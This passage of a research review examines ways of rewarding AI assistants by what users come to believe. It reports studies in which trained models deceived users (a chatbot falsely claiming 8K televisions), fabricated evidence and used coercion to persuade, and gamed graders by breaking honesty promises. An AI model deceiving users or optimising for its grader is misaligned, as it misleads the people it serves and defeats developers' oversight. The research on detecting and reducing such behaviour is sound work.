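The alternative is to reward what the replies lead to.

### Rewarding what a reader can predict

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, moved the reward from the text to its reader. They call a model *linguistically calibrated* if its answers enable readers to make calibrated forecasts. A reader sees a text $z$ and a related question $x$, and gives each possible answer a probability. If $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability on the true answer $y$, the reward is

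$$R = \log f(x,z)_y.$$

This is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. If readers believe the confidence a model states, the model does best by stating its actual confidence. In the cough session, a reader who believed the tablet couldn't be responsible would give it a probability near zero, and the reward would be very low if the tablet turned out to be the cause.

The training had three steps:

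1. The researchers took trivia questions with known answers and had a model turn each into an open request, such as to write a paragraph about the topic.
2. They sampled many paragraphs per request from Llama 2 7B, a small open model. Another model merged them into one paragraph that stated each claim with a confidence matching how often it had appeared. Llama then learned to write paragraphs like these.
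3. Llama wrote new paragraphs, a reader answered the original trivia questions from them, and reinforcement learning made the better-rewarded kinds of paragraph more likely.

Because human readers would have been too slow for the last step, the team trained small models to extract the possible answers from a paragraph and give each a probability. They then tested the finished assistant with real people.

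Band and colleagues compared the calibrated version with a version of Llama they had trained to get facts right. Its readers made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of the factual version and were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions. It also appeared in biographies, which neither version was trained on. When asked about the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the factual version listed dates and jobs without expressing doubt. The calibrated version gave 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren. Its readers were about as well calibrated as GPT-4's readers, although GPT-4 has far more factual knowledge.

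The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, which real users don't do. Many of the confidence statements were percentages, and readers may interpret a phrase such as "fairly likely" in different ways. More importantly for a session, the reward covers only one text and one later question, not what the reader asks next.

### Scoring a reply by the conversation it leads to

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, extended the reward to later turns. Their method, CollabLLM, scores a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the reply, $F$ a possible future and $g$ the user's goal, the *multiturn-aware reward* is

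$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[R^*(h, m, F \mid g)\right].$$

The score $R^*$ is the sum of how well the conversation achieved the goal and how engaging a model judged it to be, minus a penalty for length. To estimate a reply's average score, the researchers simulated the next few turns several times, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. They used the replies with higher average scores as the preferred examples in training.

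In one case, a user asked for a program to split a text file into words. One reply gave a complete program that also changed the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked about the user's requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the complete program higher, although it was wrong. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the questions, because they led to a correct program later.

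The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with the same model under an instruction to ask clarifying questions. These are the results for the main version:

| Task | Measure | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an article | Similarity to a target article, out of 100 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 5.1% |
| Programming | Programs that passed the tests | 11.0% | 13.0% | 18.2% |
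| Mathematics | Correct final answers | 12.5% | 16.5% | 32.0% |

The average gain of 18.5% is relative and amounts to only 2 to 4 points. Interactivity ratings, which a model gave, rose by 46.3% on average. The maths part of that figure uses the weaker of two baselines, and with the stronger one the average is about 44%. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and the computation needed for simulation.

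CollabLLM also helped people in a study where 201 participants each wrote a document with an assistant over at least eight turns. It raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original Llama. But it sometimes asked unnecessary questions, and some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, compared with 96% for GPT-4o.

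In principle, this reward can attribute the failure of the cough session to its first reply, since simulated conversations that start with the allergy claim would tend to end with advice about dust mites. But a simulation that covers only the next two turns might stop before the allergy tablets fail. The task score is also based on the solution in the transcript, which isn't always what the user believes. The human study measured satisfaction with documents that had no right answer.

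### Feedback after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, kept users' ratings but changed when the user gives them. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The *foresight value* of a conversation is how well the user expects things to turn out, given what they believe when it ends. The *hindsight value* replaces that belief with a separate model of the world:

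$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\left[U(s)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[U(s)\right].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $U(s)$ is how well the user can expect to do in that state, $b$ is the user's belief after the conversation and $P$ is the world model's belief. An assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic. Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution, so buying a television is worth 1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant makes her 90% sure that a television has 8K, the foresight value of buying it is 0.8, but if it doesn't have 8K, the hindsight value is −1.

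The researchers built a simulated shop with three products per customer. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, who talked to the chatbot and bought one product or none. It then compared two conversations and chose the one with better service. In ordinary training, it chose straight after the purchase, while in hindsight training it first received information about the outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on about 10,000 comparisons for each task.

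*True utility* was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Under ordinary feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot learned to say that televisions had 8K when none of them did. Under hindsight feedback, satisfaction and true utility rose together.

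In a study with 200 people, participants shopped with a version of Llama 3 8B and rated it twice:

| Training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The early ratings are almost the same, so a developer who collected only those couldn't tell which chatbot misled people. Hindsight training on shopping also helped elsewhere. It raised Llama 3's average score for avoiding hallucination on one benchmark from 0.44 to 0.50, while ordinary training lowered it to 0.43.

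However, participants chose from a few fixed questions and received replies written in advance, and the comparisons used in training came from a model, not from customers. A shop is also easy to simulate because a table lists every feature. To simulate the cough, the world model would need accurate information about when an ACE-inhibitor cough can start. If it made the same mistake as the assistant, the simulated outcome would confirm the allergy. Liang and colleagues claim only that such mistakes give the assistant no incentive to deceive, because nothing it tells the user can change the world model. That holds only if the world model doesn't take the conversation as input.

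### A reward for improving beliefs

None of these methods rewards an assistant for making a user's beliefs more accurate over a session, but such a reward is easy to write down. Let $B_t$ be the user's Brier score after turn $t$, where lower is better, and let $B_0$ be the score at the start. Reward each turn for the improvement it brings:

$$r_t = B_{t-1} - B_t.$$

Over a session of $T$ turns, every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

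$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = (B_0 - B_1) + (B_1 - B_2) + \dots + (B_{T-1} - B_T) = B_0 - B_T.$$

The total is the user's gain over the starting belief, measured in Brier scores.

If Ana and Ben, the two users from the scoring example, both start at 50%, their rewards are:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.39 | +0.15 | +0.33 | +0.12 | 0.21 |
| Ben | +0.16 | +0.03 | +0.02 | 0 | 0.21 |

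A single reward at the end would credit all four replies to Ana with 0.21, including the one that misled her. Separate rewards show where the harm and the repair happened, so a training method can credit each reply with the changes from its own turn onwards. The reply at turn two gets $0.64 - 0.04 = 0.60$, with nothing deducted for the damage at turn one. The misleading reply still gets 0.21, because Ana recovered. Training needs many sessions from the same opening to show that sessions usually end worse after such a reply.

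Crediting each reply only with the change it produces would penalize Ana's first reply immediately, but it also encourages short-sighted choices. Suppose the man starts at 50% on the true cause of his cough. A quick answer takes him to 70%, a gain of 0.16, and he leaves satisfied. Asking about sneezing and itchy eyes gains nothing at turn one, but his answer lets the assistant take him to 90% at turn two, for a total gain of 0.24. An assistant that always picks the reply with the largest immediate gain would give the quick answer, leaving him less confident in the true cause than if it had asked the question.

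How often this matters depends on the task. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to play twenty questions, using a "belief reward" for each rise in the probability that the model itself gave to the secret word. In a test before training, they sampled eight questions at every turn and asked the one that raised this probability most. All three models they tried won more games with this short-sighted rule, presumably because a question that narrows the possibilities now rarely does harm later. After training, the larger model won 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% without the belief reward. Training collapsed when the belief reward had too much weight.

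Auzina and colleagues counted rises in belief and ignored falls. This made training more stable, but rises and falls no longer cancel out. If an assistant were rewarded this way for a user's beliefs, Ana's session would score 0.60 and Ben's 0.21. The assistant would do best by misleading people and then correcting them. Twenty questions leaves less room for this, because the beliefs are the model's own and the answers come from someone else.

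In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to persuade simulated listeners, using the full change in a listener's belief, including decreases, as a reward. After each turn, they asked the listener yes/no questions in a temporary copy of the conversation, so the questions couldn't affect what followed. The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version without the belief reward. But they used the questions to measure whether the listener was becoming more open to a proposal, not whether the listener's beliefs were true.

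Rewards of this form resemble *potential-based shaping*, a standard technique that adds intermediate rewards without changing which behaviour is best. That guarantee holds only if the final value is the same in every session. Here that value is the listener's final belief, which varies, so the added reward favours sessions that end with a higher belief. Liu and colleagues also gave a separate reward for the listener's decision, because a model could otherwise keep making the listener feel better without ever asking for a decision.

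The total depends only on the start and end of the session, so Ana's and Ben's sessions get the same total. *MaxIM* (2026) shows the risk of rewarding only the end result, using models that keep a running summary of a conversation for an assistant. Two versions rewarded only for the final summary scored 8.98 and 8.79 out of 10 on it, close to the full method's 9.00. But the live assistant did worse with these versions than with no summary, because errors at earlier turns misled it. To account for users who may leave early, a developer could weight the improvement at each turn by the share of users who leave at that turn. With the departure rates from the scoring example, Ana's session would score about 0.09 and Ben's about 0.20.

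### Do the gains reach people?

Training needs far more sessions than developers can run with people, so it usually relies on simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tested in May 2026 whether gains from this training carry over to real users. The study trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B in simulated conversations of up to five exchanges and rewarded each copy with two judges' scores for the whole conversation. The copies differed only in which simulator they trained with. One simulator was a larger Qwen model told to role-play a user, which is the most common approach. The other was the same larger model after further training on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

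Next, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose one.

| Comparison | Win rate of the assistant named first |
|---|---|
| Role-play-trained against untrained | 50.6 ± 4.2% |
| Trained on the human-data simulator against untrained | 58.1 ± 3.8% |
| Trained on the human-data simulator against role-play-trained | 57.3 ± 3.8% |

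Training against the role-playing simulator raised the judges' scores from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator, but it made no detectable difference to people. In conversations with the simulator built from human data, the role-play-trained assistant scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. A developer can therefore get an early warning by testing an assistant with a simulator it hasn't trained against.

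Giving the role-playing simulator personas, such as an impatient user, helped somewhat on an automated test, but running it on a stronger model didn't. A larger version of the simulator built from human data did produce better assistants.

The result seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which also trained against a role-playing simulator but pleased real users. CollabLLM started from a larger model and used a different reward, and its participants rated one assistant instead of choosing between two, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Both human studies measured people's preferences in writing tasks. On the automated test, the choice of simulator made no significant difference for maths and coding, where a good reply depends mostly on solving the problem. An inquiry like the man's also has a correct answer, but its outcome depends on how he reacts to each reply as well.

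A belief reward requires a simulator that changes its beliefs as a person would. Moore (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that models given only role-play instructions don't do this. They scored 64 for human-likeness, while a simulator that updates its beliefs by an explicit Bayesian method scored 81 and a human reference scored 80. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) takes a related approach, rewarding a simulated listener for reaching the belief that a mathematical model of human judgment predicts. Some of the models it uses give evidence too much or too little weight.

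Other recent work focuses on what simulated users say. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, note that simulators built from human data sound natural but wander off task, and they reward their own simulator for both staying on task and sounding natural. *MIMESIS* (2026) and Naous and colleagues also use a simulator's private reactions to train assistants. Those reactions reflect how well the simulated user thinks the assistant is doing, so they could be favourable after a confident mistake.

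### True beliefs by the wrong means

Training an assistant to produce true final beliefs rewards any method of producing them, including deception. An assistant that suspects lisinopril could tell the man, citing an invented trial, that the tablet causes 95% of such coughs. If the tablet is the cause, this lie would improve his Brier score more than an honest explanation would.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) showed that training can readily produce this kind of behaviour. The trained models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. A larger Qwen model played a juror and reported its belief in conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final belief minus its starting belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

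For the smaller model, the average rise in the juror's belief went from 0.49 to 0.86 when the juror started at 10%. The prosecutor went from inventing about one piece of evidence per case to more than six, and became more coercive, using phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". The fabrication carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which weren't part of the training. Honest strategies such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from dishonest ones.

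That reward ignored whether the defendant was guilty. A reward for accurate beliefs would at least penalise fabrications that lead people to the wrong answer. It would also discourage exaggeration when the assistant is unsure, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. But it could still encourage fabrication when the assistant knows the answer and making something up is the quickest way to convey it. The user would then be right about the answer but misinformed about whatever the assistant made up.

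One possible reply is to reward the user's answers to questions the assistant didn't see in advance. After the session, the evaluator might ask the man how common these coughs are, and the invented trial would make him answer badly. Linguistic calibration already works somewhat like this, since Llama saw only the open request, not the question that determined its reward. But those requests came directly from the questions. An assistant might also learn to predict what evaluators usually ask and invent claims only about other things.

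The developer can also penalise dishonest means. Wei and colleagues got the best balance by combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a few honest examples and a penalty for misconduct. Their small models then persuaded honestly about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Training a model to detect fabrications didn't reliably make it more honest. Asking the model whether it has invented something isn't enough, because the models more often accepted such false claims as true as training went on. A separate checker with access to the sources would be safer, though a persuasive model may learn what the checker misses.

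Evaluators could also ask users to explain their reasons. If the man says that the cough can start months after the first tablet, he has a true reason and can use it again when he next changes medicines. If he cites the trial, the evaluator can look it up. Asking for explanations favours articulate people, though, and an assistant could coach users to recite a good explanation they don't understand. None of the studies here tested this method as a reward.

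### Models that learn to please the grader

Each of these safeguards adds another grader, and a model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what the developer intends. The two are hard to tell apart while the grader rewards the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. If each copy then favours the behaviour its own grader supposedly rewards more than the other copy does, beliefs about the grader must be influencing the copies' behaviour.

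In July 2026 they reported results for versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Over a wider set of coding tests, the model's tendency to do what the grader rewards also generally increased during the run.

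These were unreleased versions without the safety training that a public model receives, and the tests didn't involve helping people form accurate beliefs. They still suggest how a belief reward could go wrong. A model could learn to exploit the final questionnaire, or the way the simulated user reaches a verdict, and real users would benefit only when the same tricks happened to help them. Unpredictable questions make this harder. Developers would also need to test whether users still end up well informed when nothing in the session indicates that it is being scored.

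### The closest existing systems

No published system appears to train an assistant directly on how accurate real users' beliefs become over a session. Several come close, but each lacks something:

| Training method | Whose belief sets the reward | Does the reward depend on the truth? | Several turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band and colleagues | A model acting as reader | Yes | No |
| Auzina and colleagues | The assistant itself | Yes | Yes |
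| Liu and colleagues | A simulated listener | No | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues | A simulated juror | No | Yes |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | A simulated listener | Yes | Yes |

In the BASIS project, Ruan and colleagues also used reinforcement learning. They rewarded Qwen3-8B for working out what the user believes and for solving the problem, but not for making the user's beliefs more accurate.

The nearest match is *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one of its four tasks, a seller knows five facts about a house and talks to a buyer who doesn't. After each of the seller's messages, a model estimates what the buyer now believes about each fact. *Belief misalignment* is the gap between those beliefs and the truth, so it can detect a seller who misleads only through hints or omissions. It agreed with people's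 judgments of deception better than the other measures tested, such as counting false statements.

Training against this measure reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-trained models. But the buyer was a language model that wasn't prompted to suspect deception, and another model estimated its beliefs. The seller also had a complete list of the facts, whereas the assistant in the cough session misled the man because it was wrong about lisinopril. Penalizing deception can't supply that missing knowledge.
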